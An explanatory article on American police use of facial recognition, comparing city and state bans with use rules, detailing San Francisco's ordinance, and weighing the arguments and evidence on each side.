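# Banning or regulating dangerous AI deployment, and what the record on police facial recognition shows

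## How police use facial recognition and how governments restrict it

Facial recognition software measures how similar two pictures of faces are. American federal agencies have used it for more than two decades, and local police departments widely adopted it over the past ten years or so, mostly to identify unknown people in photographs. Since 2019, some cities and states have banned their police from using it. Others allow it under written rules on purposes, testing, record-keeping and disclosure, and several places that first banned it have since replaced the ban with rules.

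Few people on either side think police should use facial recognition without any limits. They disagree about whether bans or regulation limit harm better in practice. They also disagree about entrenchment, the process by which permitting a technology under rules makes it harder to remove later. There is a similar dispute over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, with some people wanting a halt and others wanting regulation. The police record bears on that dispute because American governments have tried both approaches on the same AI technology during the same years.

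### From a photograph to a suspect

In September 2015, two undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man who called himself "Midnight". One of them photographed him on an old phone. The officers did not know his name, so police ran the grainy pictures through FACES, a system the Pinellas County sheriff operates for agencies across the state, according to the ABA Journal's *As facial recognition software becomes more ubiquitous*. In a facial recognition search like this one, police compare a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces, after the event, to get a list of possible matches.

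Specialists call the picture from the scene the probe image. It usually comes from a security camera or an officer's body-worn camera. An analyst can submit it unedited or first change the angle of the head or a feature of the face. These edits can affect the accuracy of the search.

The software then performs three operations, which the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* lists as detection, feature extraction and comparison. It finds the face in the picture and converts it into a template, a string of numbers that represents the face and that only the same system can read. Then it compares the probe's template with a known person's and computes a similarity score, as the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains, and repeats this across the whole database, or gallery. Galleries vary widely in size. The sheriff's office in Washington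 County, Oregon, had about 300,000 mugshots in 2019. Clearview AI, a company that sells searches to police, claims more than 50 billion images from public websites, according to the Royal Examiner's *Facial Recognition in Policing is Getting State-by-State Guardrails*.

The result is a candidate list, a ranked set of similar faces. Its contents depend heavily on how many top matches the system returns and on the similarity threshold a face must meet, two settings described by Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025). If the threshold is low, the operator gets a list even when the person sought is not in the gallery. Raising it excludes more strangers but also misses some people who are in the gallery.

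A larger gallery also tends to produce more false matches. If a stranger's face cleared the threshold once in every million comparisons, a search of 12 million photographs would return about twelve strangers on average, and a search of 50 billion about 50,000, before any cap on the length of the list. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, an article by Yu and Wessler for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes the output as similar faces, "most or all of whom aren't actually a match".

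The National Academies report that with today's best algorithms and a sufficiently clear picture, 99.9 percent of searches return the correct entry from a government database of 12 million people in under a second. But a still from a ceiling camera may not be clear enough, and a search can't identify a thief whose photograph is not in the database.

A person then has to review the software's matches. In Jacksonville the system returned several possible matches, including Willie Allen Lynch, a local man with a criminal record. The two officers identified him as the seller, and police arrested him. In other cases an analyst picks a candidate and gives the name to a detective. The detective may look for evidence that does not depend on the face, such as fingerprints or proof of where the person was that day, or may go straight to a photo line-up, in which a witness chooses among several pictures.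 Margaret Kovera, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, warned in the Royal Examiner article that a line-up is a weak check on a facial recognition match. The software has already selected someone who looks very like the culprit, so a witness can easily choose an innocent person.

For that reason, many police policies contain a lead-only rule, under which a match may start an investigation but may not by itself justify an arrest. Clare Garvie, then at Georgetown's law school, told the ABA Journal that it is often unclear how much more evidence an officer needs. By April 2026, Yu and Wessler had counted fourteen people whom police wrongly arrested after false matches. Defendants may also never learn that a search took place. Lynch's lawyer learned of the search eight days before the trial. The trial court refused to make prosecutors hand over the other candidates. Lynch received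 eight years in prison, and an appeal failed.

### Scanning a crowd

In live facial recognition, cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares each one with a watchlist and alerts an operator when somebody resembles a person on it. Unlike a search, which begins with a crime and a picture, live scanning checks everyone who walks past, nearly all of whom the police have no reason to look for. In an intermediate form, which NPL calls operator-initiated, an officer photographs someone on a mobile device and submits the picture for an immediate search.

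American agencies were slower to adopt live scanning, and some early trials went badly. In 2018 New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority tested it on drivers crossing the Robert F. Kennedy Bridge. According to an internal email, the system detected 0 percent of faces within acceptable parameters. Seattle's police had already ruled out live scanning in a 2016 policy that let them search photographs but not track people in real time.

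The constitutional limits on police facial recognition are unsettled. Spivack and Garvie (2023) suggest that identifying and following people without a warrant may violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures, because the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the amendment protects privacy in a person's movements over time. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told the ABA Journal that existing doctrine does not give a face in public this protection, though he thought the newer cases might change that. Congress had passed no law on the matter by January 2025, which left the decision to cities, counties and states.

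### Four legal instruments

Where no law or policy addresses facial recognition, a police department can start using it. Legislators have changed that default in four main ways, which differ in practice in who must act before police can run a search and what happens if no one acts.

| Instrument | What it is | Who must act before police can use the technology | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | A law or order forbidding an agency to use the technology, with no end date | The body that made the ban must repeal or amend it | The prohibition continues |
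| Moratorium | A prohibition meant to last until a date or until stated conditions are met | With an end date, nobody; with conditions, whoever must meet or certify them | With an end date, it lapses and use becomes lawful; with conditions, it continues |
| Use rules | Laws or policies that permit the technology subject to procedures | The police, and a judge too where the rules require a warrant | The permission continues, within the rules |
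| Surveillance oversight ordinance | A city law requiring public notice and council approval before an agency acquires or uses surveillance technology | The agency must apply and the council must approve | New use does not begin |

California prohibited police from using facial recognition with body cameras, but the prohibition expired in January 2023. The legislature neither renewed nor replaced it (Laperruque, 2025, *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*). Because the prohibition had an end date, the practice became lawful again without a vote to allow it.

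Use rules vary so much in strictness that the label can mislead. Montana in 2023 and Utah in 2024 became the first states to require a warrant, so a judge must approve a search beforehand except in cases such as emergencies. Maryland limits police searches to a list of serious crimes and requires prosecutors to tell defendants about the search. Washington and Colorado impose testing and reporting requirements on agencies. The only Alabama rule in Laperruque's survey is a lead-only rule, which doesn't require detectives to get permission before searching.

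An oversight ordinance sets a procedure and does not itself permit, restrict or ban facial recognition. Under it, a council can refuse a system, approve it, or approve it with a policy that sets rules for its use. Some cities have adopted both an oversight ordinance and a ban.

Some halts on police facial recognition happen without a legislative vote. In February 2026, the day after a contentious public hearing, Milwaukee's police department told city officials by email that it would "voluntarily issue a moratorium" on all use of the technology. Brower (2026), the alderman who published the email, called the moratorium a ban in *The correct call*. Holmes (2026), in *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*, added "for now" in the headline. Holmes's description is more accurate, since a department that stops by its own decision can generally resume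 on its own.

### From San Francisco to 2026

Oregon passed the first state limit in 2017, but it applied only to body cameras. In 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban government use. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, also banned it that year. Catherine Crump, who directs a technology law clinic at Berkeley, told the ABA Journal that she had never before seen communities halt a surveillance technology. Cities had usually debated a new police tool and then adopted it with promises of oversight.

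Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020 and five more municipalities that added them in 2021. The bans were concentrated in a few states. A February 2021 list from the Tenth Amendment Center, an advocacy group, includes seven cities and towns in Massachusetts, among them Boston, and three in California. It also includes Portland, Oregon; Madison, Wisconsin; and Minneapolis, where the council had just voted 13 to 0 for a ban. A 2021 Maine law prohibits the technology in most of government, including public schools, but lets police use it under strict regulation. The ACLU of Maine negotiated this compromise with the state police and the bill's sponsor.

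After this wave of bans, Biometric Update found no new ones in 2022 or 2023. Virginia dropped its prohibition on local police use in July 2022, a year after approving it, and New Orleans also moved from a ban to rules. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the reversal to rising crime and lobbying by the companies that make the software. States still kept passing rules on police use. Laperruque counts a dozen states with some limit in 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024.

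Sources differ on how many places fall into each group in late 2026. Yu and Wessler wrote in April 2026 that more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions had banned police use "at all". The ACLU (2024) gave the same figure for jurisdictions halting "most or all" police use, naming Boston, Minneapolis, Pittsburgh, San Francisco, Jackson in Mississippi, King County in Washington, and the state of Vermont. The ACLU's wording is safer because Laperruque classes Vermont as a state that limits searches to serious crimes, which is a tight use rule rather than a ban. The *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), from the Security Industry Association, a trade group, counts 23 local jurisdictions with any law specific to facial recognition, whether or not it is a ban. Bans on police use therefore probably number in the low twenties at most, nearly all of them local, and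 the total has barely changed since 2021.

About 15 states now limit police facial recognition in some way, mostly by setting conditions on its use. The industry guide lists 13 states with specific laws, while Laperruque's survey lists 15. New Jersey may explain part of the gap, because its rule came from an appeals court rather than the legislature. Indiana, which is not among Laperruque's 15, has since passed a law against seeking an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Seven of the states in Laperruque's survey have a lead-only rule, and four require a warrant, a court order or a showing of probable cause.

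Most oversight ordinances come from cities, and councils are still passing them. Urbana, Illinois, adopted one in August 2026 that requires the city council to approve new police technology and databases, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*.

### What San Francisco's ban covers

San Francisco's supervisors first approved their ordinance 8 to 1 in May 2019. An amended version passed 10 to 1 on June 4 and took effect in July without Mayor London Breed's signature. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) states that facial recognition's danger to civil rights and civil liberties "substantially outweighs" its "purported benefits". The ordinance allowed other surveillance tools, such as licence-plate readers and drones, subject to an approval procedure, but not facial recognition.

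The central clause made it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology, or any information obtained from it. The ban on information is meant to stop an agency from getting the result of a forbidden use through another agency, a company or a private person. EFF, a digital-rights group, points out in its advice on drafting such laws that without this provision, city employees could ask somebody else to run the search. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) documents police departments that claimed they could do this anyway.

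The ordinance defines the technology as any automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify a person from the face. This covers searches, live scanning and even a phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner's face. In December 2019 the supervisors amended the chapter to let departments keep equipment with built-in face recognition. A department may possess such a device if the manufacturer installed the function, the city did not buy the device for that purpose, nobody can delete the function and nobody uses it. Departments with such equipment must certify their compliance every year.

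The City and County of San Francisco (2019) has amended its code several times, and the prohibition now applies to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device" and to information from it. Read literally, this wording might not cover a search on another agency's computer. A neighbouring clause suggests otherwise, because it excuses a department that receives facial recognition results by accident, provided that it did not ask for them and logs the event. There would be little need for that excuse if outside results were lawful.

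The ban applies to city officials, departments, boards and commissions, but not to shops, landlords, state police or federal agents. Federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port are also exempt. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt their investigations and prosecutions from the whole chapter. They must certify in writing that they need a particular technology, and either explain how the rules would obstruct their work or state that explaining this would itself obstruct it. The supervisors can hold a hearing and request an appearance, but the chapter does not let them veto the exemption.

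The text does not make clear whether the ban on facial recognition applies in emergencies. When someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury, a department may use surveillance technology, which the chapter defines to include facial recognition, for up to seven days "without following the provisions of this Chapter". The department must report to the supervisors within 60 days. But the ban applies "notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter", so each clause is worded to override the other.

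Enforcement depends on private lawsuits. A person must first give the city written notice and 30 days to correct the violation. If the city corrects it, the matter ends. Otherwise, anyone affected can ask a court to order compliance, and a winner recovers legal costs, but the chapter provides no damages or criminal penalties. The original 2019 version let any person sue over any violation. San Francisco's rule also does not itself exclude evidence that police obtain by breaking it. The model ban in the ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit* would keep unlawfully obtained matches, and any evidence derived from them, out of proceedings under the local government's jurisdiction.

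The approval procedure for other technologies has weakened more than the facial recognition ban has. Previously, the police could not use a new surveillance tool until the supervisors approved it. Proposition E, which voters passed in March 2024, lets the police acquire and use a tool before submitting a policy for it, which they must do within a year. They may then keep using the tool unless the supervisors pass an ordinance disapproving the policy. Proposition E left the facial recognition ban in place. *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) reported that the supervisors were due to consider a large bill in July 2026 with a provision that would further reduce oversight of surveillance technology.

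## The case for banning police facial recognition

San Francisco's supervisors banned facial recognition in 2019 because they judged that its dangers outweighed its benefits. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor now at Boston University, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, had made a stronger claim in August 2018. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, they called it "the most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented". They think no set of rules can secure the benefits while controlling the harms, because the most popular promises, such as finding every missing person and fugitive, would require cameras that identify everyone. Consent rules and procedural requirements are "no match" for the incentives to exploit such a system, according to an essay excerpted by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre.

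The ACLU, EFF and the digital-rights group Fight for the Future also want to keep facial recognition from the police. In 2018 the ACLU and nearly 70 other organizations asked Amazon to stop selling it to governments and asked Congress for a moratorium. All three groups later backed a federal moratorium bill. They share much of Selinger and Hartzog's reasoning. Advocates of a police ban disagree about whether to ban private use too.

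### Faces and obscurity

Selinger and Hartzog (2020), in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement From Using Facial Recognition Technology*, reject the claim, sometimes made by supporters of police use, that facial recognition is the new fingerprinting. Taking fingerprints requires physical contact, but an officer can photograph a whole crowd from a distance without anyone noticing. People can't easily protect themselves, since covering the face often looks more suspicious than covering the hands. Software can also analyse a face for more than identity, for instance to guess at emotions.

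The databases already exist, too. Selinger and Hartzog cite figures from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, showing that the FBI could search about 640 million photographs, including driver's licence and passport pictures, but held only 145 million fingerprint records. In a 2019 essay for The New York Times, they wrote that most Americans were in effect in "a perpetual police lineup" simply for having a driver's licence.

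These features matter because they threaten what Selinger and Hartzog call obscurity. Information is obscure, and so at least partly safe, when it is hard to obtain or understand. A stranger could in principle identify you from a picture of your face, but as Northeastern University's *Introduction to Identification Technologies* points out, this is rarely worth the effort. *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024) explains obscurity in terms of transaction costs, meaning the time, money and labour that an action takes. When these are high, people can join a protest without ending up on a police list, live down youthful mistakes and run errands unobserved.

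Few laws protect this anonymity because, until recently, people hardly needed them. No machine could reliably name a stranger from a photograph, and no officer could memorize more than a limited number of faces. Hartzog and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who in 2007 called such obstacles "latent structural constraints". People relied on them much as they would rely on a legal right. If software removes these limits and legislators put nothing in their place, people lose the protection even though no statute has changed.

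Some people may already avoid protests or places of worship if they expect the police to identify them with facial recognition. Selinger and Hartzog point to Baltimore, where police reportedly used it to find and arrest people protesting the death of Freddie Gray in police custody. The case doesn't show how many other people stayed home, and Selinger and Hartzog give no estimate.

### How people and courts get used to it

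Hartzog and colleagues distinguish between large and small losses of privacy. A "chop" creates a significant and immediate risk of harm, as when someone uses a face-search website to stalk a stranger. A "nick" creates little immediate risk, so few people resist it. Their examples include summer camps that use facial recognition to find children in photographs for their parents.

Some supporters of a ban worry about small intrusions on privacy because people get used to them. Psychologists have found that people tend to like something more after repeated exposure to it. Experiments by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe suggest that when something happens more often, people come to see it as more normal, not just more common. People who keep using a service they distrust may also persuade themselves that it is acceptable. Parents who have accepted face scans at camp may then see no reason to refuse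 them at school.

Changed attitudes can then change the law. Courts decide whether the Fourth Amendment covers a kind of surveillance by asking whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy. If people stop expecting privacy from face scans, that test protects them less. *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, criticizes courts for often declining to rule on a new surveillance practice until social norms about it become clear. By then, the practice may have shaped those norms.

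Orin Kerr, another law professor, is more optimistic. He argues that when a new tool expands police power, courts strengthen Fourth Amendment protection to restore the earlier balance. The Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on phone location records fits this theory, since the justices extended protection as tracking became easier. Hartzog and colleagues reply that the law responds mainly to large, sudden intrusions, while small ones accumulate without triggering a challenge. Still, the ruling is evidence against their bleakest claim, that Americans are "on track to tolerate everything".

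Some advocates of a ban argue that rules permitting surveillance speed its spread by making it look legitimate. American privacy law works mostly through procedure. Surveillance becomes lawful once police obtain a warrant or a company gets a user to click "I agree". In 1980, James Rule and other critics objected that under this approach organizations could claim to protect people's privacy while demanding more and more data from them. A police department with a facial recognition policy could similarly give every search an authorized purpose and a supervisor's approval, then cite that record when it asked for a larger database or live cameras.

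Selinger and Hartzog think society would be worse off even if reformers won every consent and warrant requirement they wanted. The two also oppose an exception for emergencies, because they expect exceptions to accustom people to routine use. Hartzog's *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* combines the three parts of the argument: algorithms destroy obscurity, normalization makes people value it less, and the law fails to protect it.

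### Why better accuracy could make matters worse

Many critics object to facial recognition because it makes mistakes and has tended to make more of them with women and people of colour. False matches have led police to arrest innocent people. Selinger and Hartzog share this concern, but they object mainly to the power police gain when a match is correct. They write that accurate facial recognition "might even be more dangerous", because officials would find it irresistible and use it more often.

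The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants to ban police use even if the technology is fully accurate. It gives the example of police flying a drone over a protest to identify the crowd, which more accurate software would make easier. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after a false match, has objected to both the errors and the surveillance. He said that even if the technology became accurate, he would not want officers at his daughters' door because a camera had recorded them at a protest.

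Fixing errors in facial recognition can also increase its power to track people. In *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*, Xiang (2022) describes a conflict between privacy and fairness, because reducing bias can involve collecting more data about people. Adding more pictures of Black faces to the training data may reduce false matches among Black people but also make the software better at tracking them. Barrett (2020) also separates the two harms, describing the loss of practical obscurity as near-universal and the harms of inaccurate assessment as discriminatory.

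Better algorithms would remove most of the argument from error but not the argument from power. Some errors would remain because they come from police practice. In one case, police searched with a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson because the suspect looked like him. Better software can't make that method sound, but a rule against using lookalikes could stop it without a ban. Someone who objects only to errors therefore has good reason to demand testing and standards, or a moratorium until the software meets them. The case for a ban with no end date depends on the argument from power.

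Campaigners often use both arguments at once. In 2018 the ACLU tested Amazon's software on photographs of members of Congress, and it wrongly matched some of them, disproportionately members of colour, to people in arrest photographs. That result supports stricter testing, but Amazon could answer it by improving the software. Stark (2019) made an objection that better software would not remove, comparing facial recognition to plutonium and calling it "intrinsically socially toxic" whatever its makers intend. In the R Street Institute's *Democrats Weigh Restricting Private-Sector Use of Facial Recognition*, Caleb Watney, then a fellow at the centre-right think tank, dismissed the comparison as little more than sloganeering. The case for a police ban needs only the weaker claim that police will have both the means and the incentive to identify people too widely.

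The argument from power is also stronger against live scanning than against a single search. A camera network that identifies everyone in a crowd ends obscurity for all of them. If police get a warrant to search a mugshot database for a murder suspect, almost everyone else remains as obscure as before. Selinger and Hartzog's case against such limited uses therefore depends heavily on the slippery-slope argument that these uses help build and legitimize a system police will later use more widely.

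### A rule that is easier to check

Another argument for a ban is that outsiders can check compliance more easily. Under a complete ban, an auditor mainly has to find out whether police ran or obtained a search. If rules allow some searches, the auditor may also have to establish whether the offence qualified, how an analyst edited the picture, what a detective did before making an arrest and whether prosecutors told the defendant. Some of these facts may not be recorded.

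EFF cites a Washington Post investigation which found that officers routinely broke the rule that a match is only a lead, arresting the software's most likely match without first investigating for themselves. A Miami assistant police chief had told Congress that the department treated matches "like an anonymous tip". But the Post found that Miami police had jailed Jason Vernau after a false match, despite readily available evidence that would have cleared him. EFF concludes that police cannot be trusted with the technology at all. A more cautious conclusion is that outsiders can't rely on a department's word that its officers follow the rule.

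Hartzog and colleagues add that a bright-line ban keeps protecting people even if they get used to surveillance. They admit that bans are inflexible and harder to pass. A ban also protects people only while it remains in force, and voters and legislators may repeal it if getting used to surveillance changes their views.

Compliance with a ban can be hard to check. A department with no authorized searches has no search log to audit, so an auditor has to look for searches that officers have reason to hide or that another agency ran. Exceptions also make it less clear what is banned. San Francisco's ban has an exception for results the police did not request, so an auditor there may need to find out how the department got a result as well as whether it has one.

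### Is there a slippery slope?

The main objection to Selinger and Hartzog is that they assert a slippery slope without showing it. Hartzog and colleagues accept that anyone who predicts one must identify what would drive it and explain why nobody would stop it in time. One of their answers comes from the law professor Eugene Volokh, who argues that an early decision can lower the cost of a later one. For example, a town might buy street cameras under a fair policy, with support from residents who oppose facial recognition. If the price of adding facial recognition then fell until it was trivial, opponents would have to argue against a cheap upgrade to equipment the town already owned.

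This mechanism is plausible, and it does not require people to change how they feel about surveillance. It could also apply to a police department that already has the software and database from searching photographs when it considers live scanning. But a council can still refuse a cheaper upgrade, so the example shows a pressure rather than an inevitable result.

The evidence that familiarity changes attitudes to surveillance is weaker. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain whether routine surveillance makes people favour it, how widespread the effect is and whether it carries over from one setting to another. They say researchers still need to do the ideal studies, which would follow people for years. They would rather legislate now because they fear normalization will have gone too far by the time the results arrive.

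They also cite smart glasses. The public reacted angrily to Google Glass in 2013 but was more enthusiastic about later products from Meta and Apple. That fits their theory, though the newer products may be more useful or better designed. The timing of the city bans is evidence against the theory. Apple introduced Face ID in 2017, so many Americans were already unlocking their phones with their faces when cities began passing bans in 2019. Familiarity with that use did not prevent resistance to police use, though less than two years may be too short to test the theory. The record after governments adopted bans or rules is a more direct test of the slippery-slope argument than general experiments on exposure.

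### Phones, shops and landlords

The obscurity argument doesn't condemn using your face to unlock your own phone, though critics say it would. Face ID checks whether the person holding the phone is its owner, encrypts the face data and stores it on the device, so it doesn't help anyone identify strangers from a distance. Hartzog and colleagues call its initial deployment "barely a privacy encroachment at all", although they note that police can unlock a phone by holding it up to its owner's face.

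The normalization argument counts against phone unlocking, and Selinger and Hartzog largely accept this. Hartzog and colleagues think daily face scans may make people readier to accept facial recognition elsewhere. In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, Selinger and Hartzog (2020) doubt that consent can justify any use of the technology, including verifying someone's identity, partly because one person's consent doesn't protect everyone else's shared interest in obscurity. But a legislature can accept the obscurity argument without adopting this wider view, by banning police from using facial recognition to identify people while letting everyone, including police officers, unlock their phones with it.

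Another objection is that a police ban leaves private companies free to build the same systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and how false matches led staff to confront customers and search an 11-year-old girl. Watney argued that consumers have plenty of choice in products such as phones and photo storage, but admitted that cases where people don't clearly opt in raise hard questions. A shop that scans every customer's face is one of those cases.

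Supporters of a police ban disagree about whether to ban private use as well. EFF opposes a general ban on private use because it would outlaw phone locks, research into bias and public demonstrations of how the technology works. It supported Portland's ban on government use but not the city's ban on private use in places open to the public. EFF wants the law to require companies to get written opt-in consent and to give individuals the right to sue. Illinois has had such a law since 2008, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under it. EFF would also forbid governments from buying or using results from private systems.

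Fight for the Future belongs to a New York coalition that backs state bills against the use of facial recognition not only by police but also by landlords, schools and businesses open to the public, according to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. This is closer than a police-only ban to the position of Selinger and Hartzog, who distrust consent rules for companies as much as procedures for police. A police-only ban would leave in place much of the normalization they fear. It would still restrict the agencies that can arrest people, and they wrote in 2019 that even limited prohibitions, such as one on facial recognition in police body cameras, "would be an important start".

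## The case for allowing it under rules

Some people who fear police facial recognition still want to allow it. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, directs the Policing Project, which works with police and residents on rules for policing. In *Written Testimony of Barry Friedman* (2021), he told a House subcommittee that the technology threatens privacy, can discourage protest and harms Black communities most. He had "wrestled with" the idea of a ban but thought strict rules could secure the benefits and remove most of the harm. He offered Congress's cautious approach to DNA evidence as a model.

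Friedman would let police run a facial recognition search on a photograph when they investigate a serious crime, but not track people from camera to camera. He also said police should not use facial recognition until rules are in place, except perhaps in controlled experiments. Most states had no such rules in 2021, so his advice amounted to a moratorium across most of the country. In the short run, he and the supporters of a ban wanted much the same thing, but they disagreed about whether any rules could be good enough to end the moratorium.

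Other supporters of regulation, including the Security Industry Association and national associations of police chiefs and sheriffs, are more comfortable with current police use. RAND Corporation researchers Osonde Osoba and Douglas Yeung argued against bans in *Bans on facial recognition are naïve*, published in The Hill in June 2020. They agreed that the software often performs poorly on women, older people and people with darker skin, but wrote that we "do not blind ourselves just because our eyes are imperfect".

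The National Academies committee, whose study the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security sponsored, called an outright ban on all facial recognition "not practically achievable". That conclusion covers phones, airports and shops as well as police, so it doesn't settle whether a city should forbid facial recognition searches by police. The members all agreed that governments should allow some uses, restrict others and prohibit others, but they did not agree on which uses belong in each group.

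### Why supporters prefer rules to a ban

Their first reason is that the tool helps solve serious crimes. Detectives often have a picture of a suspect but no name. Without software, they can look through mugshots, which Friedman called laborious and often fruitless, or publish the picture and hope somebody recognizes it. Police solve around half of American murders, a share that Senator Cory Booker called "astonishingly low" at a 2024 Senate hearing (reported by Biometric Update). Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued after San Francisco's vote that a ban makes investigations harder and does nothing about racial bias in policing (*Facial Recognition Bans Handcuff Law Enforcement*, 2019).

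A facial recognition search might also protect innocent people. Friedman cited the Innocence Project's figure that mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 69 percent of wrongful convictions overturned by DNA evidence. Christian Quinn, a retired police major from Northern Virginia, told legislators that his unit had once compared a picture with a man already in jail and told detectives they had the wrong person. But a photo line-up held after a search can also lead a witness to pick the wrong person.

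Supporters also argue that a ban leads police to hide their use of facial recognition, while rules create records of it. Osoba and Yeung wrote that if the big technology companies stopped selling to police, somebody else would start. An officer who may lawfully run a search has less reason to hide it, and a rule can require a log that auditors and defence lawyers can read. Virginia's 2021 ban bound local police but not the state police, who kept using facial recognition without specific rules. According to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), the sponsor of the bill that replaced the ban asked colleagues whether they wanted that use "with guardrails or not". But Virginia could also have extended the ban to the state police, so his question counts against a partial ban more than against a complete one. The argument also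 depends on how often police evade bans and how well they keep the records that rules require.

A third argument is that a community can choose terms that fit its needs. Friedman distinguishes "back-end" accountability, such as a lawsuit after an officer has done wrong, from "front-end" accountability, in which the public helps set the rules before police act. Miami's police department tried a version of front-end accountability in 2020. In *Prepared Remarks* (2024), Armando Aguilar, an assistant chief there, described taking a draft policy to local privacy advocates. "They hated it," he said, and the department turned several of their objections into rules. It then took public comments in two online meetings, in English and Spanish, each with about 1,300 live views. But the department still wrote its own policy, and Friedman thinks legislators should do that.

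Public opinion gives this argument some support. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Facial Recognition* (2023) summarizes work by a scholar named Kugler, who reports that people are more comfortable with the use of facial recognition to investigate major crimes than to track people at political rallies or Alcoholics Anonymous meetings. In an October 2021 Zogby poll that the Security Industry Association cites, 75 percent of Virginians considered police use appropriate and beneficial. Support was weaker in a national survey the next year, in which 46 percent called police use a good idea and 27 percent a bad one. Kugler suggests that discomfort among a substantial minority could justify banning some uses, even if the majority approves.

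A broad ban can also forbid things nobody meant it to. Vermont's legislators discovered that their 2020 law covered software for analysing seized evidence of child sexual exploitation, and they passed an exemption in 2021. Minneapolis included an exemption for its child sex crimes unit in its ordinance from the start. Since exemptions solved the problem in both places, overbreadth is a reason to draft a ban carefully, but not necessarily to abandon it.

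The last argument is that a ban is politically vulnerable when crime rises, since one brutal unsolved murder can persuade legislators that the ban is hindering detectives. A rule that permits searches in murder cases would let police act while keeping the other limits in place. Virginia's legislators had a serial killer in mind when they debated repeal. New Orleans voted 4 to 2 in July 2022 to let police request searches in violent crime cases, during what Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022) called a violent crime surge. Most city bans survived the same years, however, so backlash is not inevitable. Legislators under the same pressure can also loosen rules, for instance by adding offences to the permitted list.

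### Does facial recognition solve more crimes?

Three of these arguments would matter much less if the first were false. In 2021 Friedman, who favours permitting some use, said the public had "nothing but anecdote" to go on. Nobody knew how many departments used facial recognition, how often it succeeded or how many suspects police would have identified without it.

That last number is the hardest to get. A department can count searches and, with some effort, arrests. To measure the benefit, it must also estimate how many of those arrests would have happened anyway, through a tip, a fingerprint or a licence plate. Without that estimate, a department that searches every picture it receives will seem to have solved many of its cases because of the software.

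Detroit has published more than most cities, but its police department has no figures on how many facial recognition searches led to an arrest or a conviction. Police there made 115 search requests in 2020, mostly for aggravated assaults and robberies, and 60 percent returned a possible match, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. A possible match may be the wrong person. In 2025, after a legal settlement had tightened the rules, police made nine searches and got one investigative lead. The department had spent almost $2.4 million on the technology by 2022.

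Miami's numbers look better but are harder to interpret. Aguilar told the Senate that detectives solved 68 percent of murders in 2023, compared with just under 45 percent for most of his career, and 58 percent of violent crimes, compared with under 38 percent. He also cited a Florida International University study in which violent crimes were 66 percent more likely to be solved when detectives used technology such as facial recognition, gunshot sensors, public cameras, licence-plate readers or phone analysis. Because the study grouped these tools together, the 66 percent figure isn't an estimate for facial recognition alone. Detectives are also more likely to use these tools when a case has good footage, and such cases are easier to solve even without them.

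Miami also had far fewer murders to investigate in 2023 (31) than in 2004 (69), which left detectives more time for each. *The Role and Impact of the Use of Information Technologies by Police*, a separate evaluation of the city's crime centre, found that the centre's technologies had a limited effect on solving sexual assaults. This is unsurprising because victims often know their attacker, and in those cases police need to prove what happened rather than identify someone.

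Comparisons between cities can give stronger evidence than one department's history. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in crime in cities that adopted the technology with the change over the same period in cities that had not. Felony violence and homicide fell more in the adopting cities, and most in those that adopted early. The study found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences.

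This is the best evidence that facial recognition reduces violence. The method controls for fixed differences between cities and for nationwide trends, but it can't easily separate the effect of facial recognition from that of other changes a department made at the same time. A police force that buys one new technology may buy several, as Miami did. The study suggests that early adopters saw larger gains because they had longer to learn how to use the software, but they also started with much less accurate versions of it. Their larger gains could partly reflect police forces that were modernizing in other ways.

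Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, found that clearance rates, the share of crimes police count as solved, fell significantly after full bans on the technology, and by similar amounts across races and genders. That suggests bans make it harder for police to solve crimes. But most bans date from 2019 to 2021, when the pandemic and the protests over George Floyd's murder disrupted policing, and the cities that passed them may have been disrupted more than others.

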